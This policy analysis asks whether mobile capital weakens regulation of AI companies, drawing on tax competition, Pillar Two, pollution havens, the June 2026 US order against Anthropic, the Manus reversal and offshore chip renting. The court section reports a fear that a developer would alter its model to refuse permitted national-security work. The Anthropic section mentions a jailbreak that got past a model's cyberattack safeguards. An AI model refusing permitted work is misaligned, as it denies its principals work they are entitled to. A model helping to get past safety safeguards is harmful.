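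Their best example of such a reaction is the US CLOUD Act. A federal appeals court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails that it stored in Europe. In 2018 Congress passed the Act, which requires US-based companies to hand over data in response to a warrant or subpoena, wherever the data is stored. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe had earlier taken a similar approach to cartels, prosecuting price-fixing agreements made abroad if they raised prices at home.

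Other governments can side with the companies. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and the more of them came, the more reason it had to please them, since much of the harm fell on other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched some of its incentives. Ireland's privacy regulator was lenient, but a common European authority limited how much companies gained from that. In 2023 the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but only because a board of European regulators overruled its proposal to impose no fine. Lancieri and colleagues overstate the case when they say that technology companies captured the regulator and so prevented it from enforcing EU law.

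Between countries, the game has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Governments keep their own rules and tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection in the United States and Europe |
| Harmonisation | Governments agree on similar rules because differences are costly | Review of international mergers |
| Unilateral imposition | One large market sets a strict rule and companies follow it everywhere | USB-C sockets on iPhones |
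| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules even if companies lose economies of scale | Laws on online content |

The game has no numbers, so it can't show how strict a rule must be before companies evade it. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional cooperation between allies, because governments care so much about being ahead. They also warn that companies may play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom, where governments keep weakening their rules to attract the same investment.

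Their forecast partly assumes that chips would become easier to get and that good training data would be the lasting constraint. The American chip controls of 2026 suggest that governments still see chips as a way to keep developers from relocating. If advanced chips stay scarce, fewer countries can host an AI company, and evasion will be harder than the Google Books case implies.

### Corporate taxes fell, then stopped falling

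Corporate tax is the strongest case for the view that mobile capital weakens governments. According to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026*, the average statutory rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a club of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax talks among a much larger group.)

Falling corporate tax rates could have causes other than competition, such as a change in economic opinion. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano tested directly for competition in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), using data from 21 countries between 1982 and 1999 to estimate how each government changed its taxes when the others changed theirs. Governments responded to one another, most strongly in their headline rates and in the average tax on a profitable investment, which are the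 figures a multinational compares when it chooses where to put a whole plant.

But the average corporate tax rate stopped falling well above zero, and was 21.2% in both 2020 and 2026. As rates fell, corporate tax revenue in low-income jurisdictions rose from 0.8% of GDP in 2000 to 3.1% in 2023, close to the 3.6% in high-income ones. A lower rate can raise more money if profits grow or governments remove deductions, so the fall in rates alone overstates how much governments gave up.

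Companies have moved profits much more readily than factories. A multinational can sell a patent to its own subsidiary in a tax haven, then pay that subsidiary to use it. The profit then appears in the haven, while the engineers stay where they are. In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman compared foreign-owned firms with local ones in the same country. Relative to the wages they paid, foreign-owned firms in havens were far more profitable than local ones. Treating the excess as shifted profit, they estimated that multinationals moved 36% of their foreign profits to havens in 2015. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have argued that such statistics count some profits twice, and the OECD reports only "suggestive evidence" that companies report profits away from their real activity. The direction of the effect is not in much doubt. Moving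 profits on paper avoids nearly all of the tax and costs little, so a is close to 1 and M is close to 0.

American tax policy combines both responses. Before 2018, according to the tax lawyers Armitage and Perez (2026) in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, US companies paid 35% on income from American operations and nothing on income they kept offshore. They now pay 21% at home and generally 14% or more abroad, so the gap has shrunk from 35 percentage points to about 7. Half of the change came from cutting the domestic rate, as the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts, and half came from extending the tax to foreign income, the kind of response that Lancieri and colleagues describe.

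### The global minimum tax

In October 2021, 136 countries and jurisdictions agreed to limit this competition with a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals, known as Pillar Two. If a multinational pays less than 15% in one country, the rules let that country or another collect the difference. For example, if a company pays 5% on its profits in a tax haven, the haven can charge the missing 10 points through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country may charge them under the income inclusion rule. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates may do so under the undertaxed profits rule.

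A haven that keeps its 5% rate then gives up revenue to foreign treasuries without saving the company any money. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), published by a network of professional advisers, counts more than 60 countries that had introduced the tax by August 2026. It also notes that the rules exempt some profit linked to a company's payroll and physical assets and treat some refundable tax credits favourably. Countries can therefore still compete for real investment, including data centres.

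*Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that three havens, Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda, expect large windfalls from the change. Guernsey's treasury lead told the newspaper that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating because of the higher tax. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and an Oxford tax specialist quoted in the same report expects companies to wait a few years before they decide. Still, the low figure is roughly what the inequality predicts, because a company that leaves Guernsey avoids very little tax when most other places charge the same.

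It is less clear that the agreement stopped the fall in rates. The OECD's 2024 statistics suggest that anticipation of the tax may have helped (Regfollower 2024). But rates had levelled off by 2020 or 2021, before the agreement was final and several years before countries began to collect the tax.

In January 2026 the participating countries made a large exception for the United States. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) traces it to a political deal the G7 countries made in June 2025, on the grounds that US law already taxes foreign profits heavily enough. From 2026, groups with an American parent are exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, but they still owe any domestic top-up tax where they operate (EY, 2026). When the package came out, only US companies qualified (Alvarez & Marsal, 2026).

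Armitage and Perez say that the deal "perhaps encourages companies to locate in the US". It may also encourage other governments to ask for the same treatment. But the exemption doesn't show that capital escaped political control, because American companies had not moved away to win it. The US used its power to protect them from other countries' taxes, while continuing to tax them itself. It had refused to join on the original terms, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American groups. Congress dropped the proposal once the G7 had agreed to the exemption.

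The participating governments are still closing gaps in the 15% minimum tax. In September 2026 they decided that a tax will generally not count towards the 15% if a country applies it to a company only when another country would otherwise charge that company a top-up (Mondaq, *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance*, 2026). They also set out how they will review one another's laws. Until then, each country had assessed its own.

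### Pollution: some factories moved, but the rules stayed

Corporate taxes are a poor guide to AI safety rules in one respect, because profits move more easily than laboratories. Environmental law is a closer comparison. The US Clean Air Act gave economists a good way to look for "pollution havens", places whose lax rules attract dirty industry. From the 1970s, the law required stricter regulation of polluting factories in counties whose air failed federal standards than in counties whose air passed.

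Michael Greenstone compared strictly regulated counties with less strictly regulated ones in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002), using about 1.75 million observations of factories. Between 1972 and 1987, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $37 billion of capital in polluting industries relative to the others. These figures don't measure losses to the country as a whole, because a job that moved from a strictly regulated county to a less regulated one counts twice in the difference, as a loss in the first and a gain in the second.

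Moves abroad were smaller. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and Foreign Direct Investment* (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that the Clean Air Act led the regulated ones to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. They did not favour developing countries, where rules are presumably laxest. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also saw the largest rise in net imports. For the average industry, those costs explained about a tenth of the growth in trade.

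The difference between counties and countries fits the inequality. A factory that moves to the next county keeps its customers, its suppliers and perhaps its workers, so Ph − Pf is small. A factory that moves abroad may lose all three. The potential savings were also usually modest. In a 1995 review, Adam Jaffe and colleagues put the cost of environmental compliance at about 2% of total costs for American industry as a whole, though it was higher in sectors such as chemicals.

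Regulation did move some industry, but Congress kept the Act, amending it in 1977 and tightening it considerably in 1990. These studies can't rule out that Congress would have gone further if factories couldn't move. They do show that a rule can survive and become stricter even as it drives out firms in measurable numbers.

Limits on car emissions even became stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, with permission from Congress. The Californian market was too large for carmakers to ignore, and a factory in Ohio or Japan had to meet the state's limits on any car it sold there. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards towards California's and let other states adopt California's newer ones. Vogel called this tightening the "California effect". He found something similar in Europe,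 where German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for the American market supported stricter European limits, which were harder for their French and Italian competitors to meet.

The California effect depends on rules about products. If California had regulated how factories made cars rather than what the cars emitted, carmakers could have built them in another state and still sold them in California. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers whether strict European AI rules might spread abroad in a similar way.

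### Which AI rules are exposed

Capital mobility puts the most pressure on governments to weaken a rule when investors can avoid nearly all of its cost by moving, when other places are almost as profitable, and when the investment hasn't been made yet. The government must also want the investment for some reason beyond its ordinary market value, and be unable to agree on a common rule with its main rivals. The pressure is weak when the law applies based on sales or ownership rather than where a company operates, when few places could host the activity, or when complying costs little compared with the profit.

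AI rules differ widely on these points. The ratings below follow from the inequality and the older cases, not from data on AI companies relocating.

| Rule | Does moving avoid the cost? | Who could host the activity instead? | Pressure to weaken the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state's tax on data centres | Almost entirely | Many other states and countries | High, especially before construction |
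| A national safety duty on training | Mostly, unless the law also covers the company's work abroad | Few countries, for the largest models | Depends on how profitable those countries are |
| A duty on anyone who sells to residents | Hardly at all | Moving doesn't help | Low, though a seller can withdraw |
| A duty that most possible hosts share | Only by moving to a country outside the agreement | The countries that stay out | Low while the agreement holds |

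*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reaches the same view of the first row, warning that a tax on data centres gives companies a reason to train and run their models in another state or country unless jurisdictions adopt it together. It is more hopeful about taxing unusually high profits from very large models, since the firms that earn them need computing power, energy, data and skilled staff on a scale that smaller rivals can't easily match.

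The national safety duty on training is the hardest row to judge, and it matters most for frontier AI. If such a duty cost an American developer $5 billion, the company would have good reason to leave for a country where it could earn almost as much, but little reason if leaving meant losing its chips, its bank accounts and half its engineers. The rule is equally strict in both cases, but they differ in Ph − Pf and M, and the American government can raise both.

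## Can an AI company move abroad against its government's will?

A government can make it expensive for a company to leave, or forbid it to. No frontier AI company has tried to leave the United States without permission, so nobody knows for certain what would happen. There is a detailed legal argument that the attempt would fail. In June 2026 the US government showed what it could do in a single evening to a developer that had stayed. China went further with Manus, a much smaller company. Beijing ordered Manus to undo its sale to an American buyer even though it had already moved to Singapore.

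### Why it would be hard to leave the United States

In a February 2026 Redwood Research essay on leaving the US, Anders Woodruff imagines a company that wants to be completely free of American leverage, perhaps because it dislikes a safety law or because officials are using their powers to punish it. The company couldn't rent computers from Microsoft or Amazon, even in Europe, so it would have to take or replace its chips, staff, money and intellectual property.

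Chips may be the largest obstacle. Smugglers often move controlled chips a few thousand at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Most of these chips sit in large data centres that officials could easily watch, and any shipper or bank that helped would also break the law. Buying new chips abroad might not work, because chipmakers depend on American equipment and software and could lose access to both.

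A desperate company could leave its American assets behind and start again abroad. Woodruff concedes that individuals could probably leave and take their own savings. But their new company would have no American investors, no major bank and no right to use the models they had left behind. He expects them to lose their competitive position unless they had been far ahead of everyone else.

All this assumes that the president wants to stop the move. Woodruff thinks the government would react much as it would if Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announced it was moving to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and the Biden administration used similar language about chips. Woodruff doubts that a company would be safe even in an allied country, because the United States has often pressured its allies. For example,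 it threatened sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

He also thinks it would be easier to stop a company from leaving than to nationalise it. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress has already given presidents the authority to block exports.

### Does the law support the argument?

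US law mostly lets the government stop an AI company from moving its chips abroad. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, apply even when a company ships its own chips. Whether it needs a licence depends on the chip and the destination, and it may not currently need one for a close ally. But the department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is-informed letter", without a public consultation or a vote. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, though a company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

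The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Woodruff relies on for freezing money and blocking deals, is harder to use here. The threat that justifies an emergency must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A Californian company that wants to move to Vienna is not obviously a foreign threat, so the president would have to say that the danger was what foreign governments might do with its models. Courts rarely question such judgements. The Act also covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but a relocating company would almost certainly meet that condition once it signed a lease abroad or transferred its assets to a foreign parent.

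Woodruff wrote soon after a court ruled against the tariffs President Trump had imposed under the same Act. He thinks the ruling makes no difference here, because a tariff is a tax and not a ban. The Act's wording supports him, since it allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions and does not mention taxes.

His claim that it would be illegal to move the company's intellectual property is weaker. The Act does not let the president restrict the export of "information or informational materials", whatever the format, except for some that export law already controls. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok. Whether a file of model weights counts as informational material is unsettled. One reader of the essay objected that export law did not seem to cover weights. If the reader is right, the government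 would need a new control before it could stop a company from sending them abroad, though it might need only a day to write one.

### What readers objected

Several readers thought Woodruff overestimated the government's determination. The same administration he expects to block a departure was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China and American companies build data centres in the Middle East. One reader warned against underestimating "the forces of capitalism". Woodruff accepted this as weak evidence against his view, but replied that when Nvidia sells chips abroad, its profits, jobs and taxes remain American, and the government can stop the sales later. If a frontier developer leaves, he argued, the country loses much of the benefit and cannot easily force the company to return.

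The reply is persuasive about a sudden departure. It also implies that a president will tolerate moves abroad as long as Americans make money from them. A company might secure that tolerance by keeping its American shareholders and paying some American tax while it moved its research and management elsewhere.

Another reader argued that a company could in effect move abroad without formally relocating, if its staff left for a foreign company. The founders and many employees of Mistral, a French AI developer, used to work for Meta and Google DeepMind, and the company buys American chips with no objection from the US government. Woodruff agreed that staff can probably move to companies like Mistral, but thought they could not catch up with their former employers without the model weights, the money and enough chips. He also thought the government would respond to a mass departure, though it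 had not responded to a trickle. He may be right about any one group of engineers. But if a government wants to keep its lead over other countries, many small departures could matter as much as one large one, and no single resignation would give officials a reason to act.

Some objections strengthened Woodruff's case. One reader thought the main obstacle was that there was nowhere to go, because any country rich enough to host a frontier developer is either a great power or under the influence of one. Woodruff answered that a company on the verge of building very powerful AI might change the balance of power between, say, Canada and the United States. The reader replied that the timing was a problem, because the company would have nothing to bargain with until it had such a system, and once it did, the American government could send soldiers to take the servers.

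### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is the closest thing to a test of these powers on a frontier developer, although the developer, Anthropic, was not trying to move abroad. Anthropic had recently filed to go public, and investors valued it at more than $900 billion, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Ten days before the order, President Trump had created a voluntary scheme for AI companies to work with the government on releasing new models.

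At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, barring foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave them access without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night because it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice.

Lutnick gave no specific reason for the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It said it had seen the method expose a few minor software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly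 all new releases. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was initially releasing its new models only to a small group of partners. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained why it had imposed them.

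The order may not have been lawful. Lawyers at Mayer Brown give several reasons to doubt it in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 say that remote access to software is not an export unless the user receives the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't have that power. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but his order applied to foreigners everywhere.

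Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers did, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada. The department withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The legal doubts made little practical difference for Anthropic, because a lawsuit would have taken at least weeks and the company's managers risked prosecution in the meantime.

The order supports Woodruff's prediction that the executive branch would be willing to act against a leading developer, even at great cost to an American company. It is weaker evidence of how a company would behave if it had decided to leave, because Anthropic expected to get its models back and had an American share sale to protect. Managers who already planned to live abroad would have less to lose by disobeying, although they would have to get themselves and their assets out before the government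 noticed.

### The Pentagon's ban, and offers from Europe

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had begun using Claude in March 2025. That September the department insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws, which allowed the department to stop its contractors from using Claude in department work.

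Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation against the company for its public statements about AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority, who accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". They ruled that the department could still reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to refuse national-security work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that one valid designation is enough to make Claude a legal risk for contractors.

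Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed decisions that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the ban still applies to Defense Department work, but not to the rest of the federal government.

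Woodruff thought that political punishment of this kind, among other things, might make a company want to leave. Politicians in Austria and elsewhere in Europe have offered to host American AI companies. A host government can provide permits and subsidies and be more receptive to a company's concerns. But Austria cannot license the export of American chips or unfreeze an American bank account. European investors would also struggle to replace American ones. According to Crunchbase figures that one of Woodruff's readers cited, venture capital investment in 2025 was about $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

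Anthropic responded with what Hirschman calls voice, which in the United States includes suing the government. It went to court, and it also tied itself more closely to American investors. On 19 November it listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is more than all the venture capital invested in Europe in 2025. Anthropic estimates that the Pentagon's ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even if that estimate is accurate, the company would have lost far more by leaving.

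### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is a more direct test, because the company did leave China. Its product is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or coding with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in mainland China in 2022, launched the agent in March 2025, and moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites media reports that the company cut its Chinese staff sharply, keeping only core technical employees, and stopped serving customers in China.

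Critics call this kind of move "Singapore washing". A company with Chinese origins takes on a Singaporean identity so that foreign governments, investors and customers will stop treating it as Chinese. The move succeeded in this respect. According to Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü*, it got Manus past American controls on technology and investment, so the company could raise money from American venture funds and use models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

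On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it had bought Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. The Chinese authorities began to investigate almost at once, although Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that China had barred two of the co-founders from leaving the country (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*).

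On 27 April 2026, China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks had prohibited the acquisition. The office ordered the companies to reverse it. Officials gave no detailed explanation.

By this time Meta had started merging Manus into its operations, and Manus's earlier investors had reportedly received their money. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione* describes the companies' separation. By June, according to Bloomberg, Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus, blocked Manus's employees from its internal systems and told its own staff not to use Manus's agent for company projects. On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again. It gave affected users until 23 August to save their work, then deleted data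 they had created since the acquisition. It resumed independent operations on 1 September, with its founders still in charge.

Ownership went back largely to investors from China. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, agreed to buy Meta's stake together with two Chinese venture firms, HSG and ZhenFund. All three had owned shares in Manus before the sale to Meta. They were to pay roughly what Meta had paid, and Tencent would become the largest shareholder, according to *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Nikkei Asia. In October Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The three earlier investors also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), which gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

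Manus is still based in Singapore, but it is moving some of its work back to China. It is forming teams to make products for the Chinese market, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. It is also recruiting researchers in Beijing and considering a share listing in Hong Kong, as Ekonomim reports in *Çinli yapay zeka Manus 500 milyon doların üzerinde yatırım topladı*.

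### Which capital escaped?

Moving abroad did not free Manus from Chinese control. Its headquarters, its customers and most of its staff were outside China, and its new owner was American, but a Chinese office still decided who could own it. China could do this because Manus kept strong technical and organisational ties to Beijing, and at least two of its founders were in China when the authorities wanted to keep them there.

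Meta got most or all of its money back but lost the business it had bought. Manus's annual recurring revenue was $100 million at the time of the sale and had reached $400 million to $500 million by June, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited by 凤凰网. Some of that growth came from Meta's advertising system. The buyers got a much larger company at the original price, and by October it was reportedly valued at $4 billion. Meta may still benefit from what its engineers learned by working with Manus, which an order to return shares can't reverse.

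If the reports are right, the Chinese investors received their share of Meta's money in December and paid a similar amount for the company the following August. They ended up with a larger stake, so they were not simply victims. Tencent could hardly have refused to cooperate with the authorities in any case, because its main business is in China.

American venture capital had the best chance of escaping Beijing's control. Benchmark, a California firm, invested in Manus in 2025 and is not among the reported buyers. If it received and kept its share of the sale price, its capital did escape, because Beijing has no comparable power over the firm.

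Moving to Singapore did not free Manus from China's control, though it did get the company around US restrictions on Chinese companies. That advantage may not last, because since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they are headquartered. If Tencent and the other Chinese investors now hold a majority, Manus stands to lose access to Claude because of how it complied with Beijing's order.

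### What each government can hold

| What the government acts on | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Can require a licence to ship them abroad, and can press foreign chipmakers to cut a company off | Has less to withhold, because the most advanced chips come from elsewhere |
| Money | Can freeze assets, and most large banks abroad will comply | Can put pressure on investors whose main business is in China |
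| Staff | Can restrict the technology they share, but can rarely stop them from leaving | Can stop them at the border |
| Ownership | Can block or reverse a foreign purchase of an American business | Reversed the sale of a company based in Singapore |
| Challenge in court | Anthropic won one case and lost another | The law makes security-review decisions final |

The United States gets most of its power from things that AI companies everywhere need, such as chips and dollars. China relies more on its control over people and over investors with business at home. A developer could in theory get around US control by finding other chips and banks, if some country offered them. A founder with a Chinese passport and parents in China may find it harder to escape Beijing's control.

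China's travel limits began before the Manus case and affect other AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon after that some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding passports. China doesn't publish a list of the people affected, so it's hard to tell how common the limits are or which are formal orders. The limits aren't always permanent. The two Manus founders appeared at the company's product launch in Singapore in September 2026, after the sale had been undone.

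An exit ban can stop only people who are still in the country. It may encourage ambitious founders to leave earlier, before officials know who they are, and to stay away. The American government has no similar power over ordinary citizens, who can generally get a passport and go, but it sometimes regulates what they do abroad. Since October 2022, for example, Americans anywhere in the world have needed a licence to help certain advanced Chinese chip factories.

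The American and Chinese systems look most alike in how they treat foreign takeovers. An American committee led by the Treasury reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the government can undo a sale that has already gone through. In 2019 it pressed a Chinese company, Kunlun, to sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had bought into three years earlier. Beijing's order to Manus was unusual mainly because Manus had already moved to another country.

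### Departures that governments may not stop

Anthropic and Manus were both well known by the time a government acted against them. A start-up with ten employees and no important product can usually move unnoticed. Beijing does not seem to have obstructed Manus's move in mid-2025, and intervened only when an American company bought it. If Manus's founders had started the company in Singapore, hired its engineers there and never had a Chinese parent company, China would have had much less to act on. Officials would also have found it harder to tell that the company was worth keeping.

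A large company could move abroad gradually by building each new data centre and research office in another country and keeping its old ones. It would not need to ship any existing chips, and no single decision would look like a departure. The Biden administration tried to limit this with a rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but the government has since withdrawn it. Woodruff expects that even a slow move would provoke a strong reaction. The June order only weakly supports this prediction, because officials were responding to a sudden security alarm, not an investment plan.

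Sometimes the home government does not want to interfere. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, the leading British AI laboratory, and the British government let the sale go ahead. DeepMind's researchers stayed in London, so Britain kept the jobs, but control of the company passed to California. Britain later changed its law. Since January 2022, anyone who wants to buy a large stake in a company doing certain kinds of AI work in Britain has had to tell the government first, and ministers can block the purchase.

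## Can a developer train its models in another country's data centres?

A developer can train its models on rented computers abroad without relocating. The most controversial users of this route are Chinese companies, which want American chips that the US government won't let anyone ship to China. They escape American controls but remain under their own government's. American developers also train models abroad and move planned data centres from one American town or state to another, mostly for other reasons.

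### How offshore training works

A Chinese developer leases servers from a company that owns a data centre in, say, the Malaysian state of Johor. It sends its training data and code there, and its engineers supervise the training over the internet. When training ends, they copy the model's weights back to China, while the chips stay in Johor. An investor quoted in *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (The Korea Times) said the chips could sit there "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

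A developer can physically carry its training data abroad instead of sending it over a network. Engineers from one Chinese company reportedly took 80 terabytes to Malaysia and trained models in data centres there, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*.

Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training their latest models in Southeast Asia in 2025, according to two unnamed people cited in The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. DeepSeek was reportedly an exception, training in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the American bans. Chinese law bars companies from taking private data out of the country, so any training that adapts a model to a Chinese client's own records has to happen in China.

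The amounts of computing power seem to be large. According to Business Standard, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ByteDance alone has reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. American companies can't sell the B200 or other chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China. These figures are uncertain because nobody publishes who rents which chips.

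### How renting became the way round

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly slower chips that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened those limits and required licences for more countries, because officials had seen Chinese organisations getting restricted goods through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new rules also covered chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. That stopped a Chinese company from buying through a subsidiary in Singapore, but the rules didn't mention renting chips.

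The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

A month earlier the same administration had restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. Within a few weeks, it had cut Chinese developers off from the best American chip they could legally buy and dropped a rule that might have stopped them from renting better ones. The people who spoke about Alibaba and ByteDance said offshore training had increased steadily since April.

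By July 2025 the US Commerce Department had drafted restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, but it took another 16 months to issue a rule. Malaysia acted sooner, and from 14 July 2025 it required a permit for anyone who exported American AI chips or shipped them through the country. This could make smuggling harder, but it didn't affect leasing, because a rented chip stays where it is.

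Washington has also relaxed its ban on selling China the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Since January 2026 the department has considered applications case by case, and the American government takes 25% of the proceeds. American conditions on the sales have delayed shipments, and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to let companies buy the chips while China's own chip industry is growing.

### The rule of November 2026

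The department released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Chinese companies had rushed to reserve capacity at foreign data centres before the rule came out, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

The first part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. It concerns their use by companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives or will give these companies the use of more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", a term National Law Review quotes from the rule.

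TPP, or "total processing performance", is the department's measure of a chip's speed. It is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A Chinese customer passes the threshold with 758 H100s, or with 334 of the newer B200s. ByteDance's reported cluster in Malaysia would have about 108 times the threshold TPP.

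The department tried to close the obvious loopholes. A customer can't avoid the restrictions by splitting its work between several sites, because linked data centres count as one. A Chinese developer can't use a spin-off to hide its involvement, because data centres are expected to find out who owns and controls their customers. It also can't ask a Singaporean company to train a model on its behalf. A seller has to obtain the results of the data centre's customer checks, and if the data centre won't supply enough information, the department presumes that the seller knew about any forbidden use.

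Data centres that already supply a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Without one, they face future export restrictions, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Their existing chips would keep working, but they might be unable to buy more.

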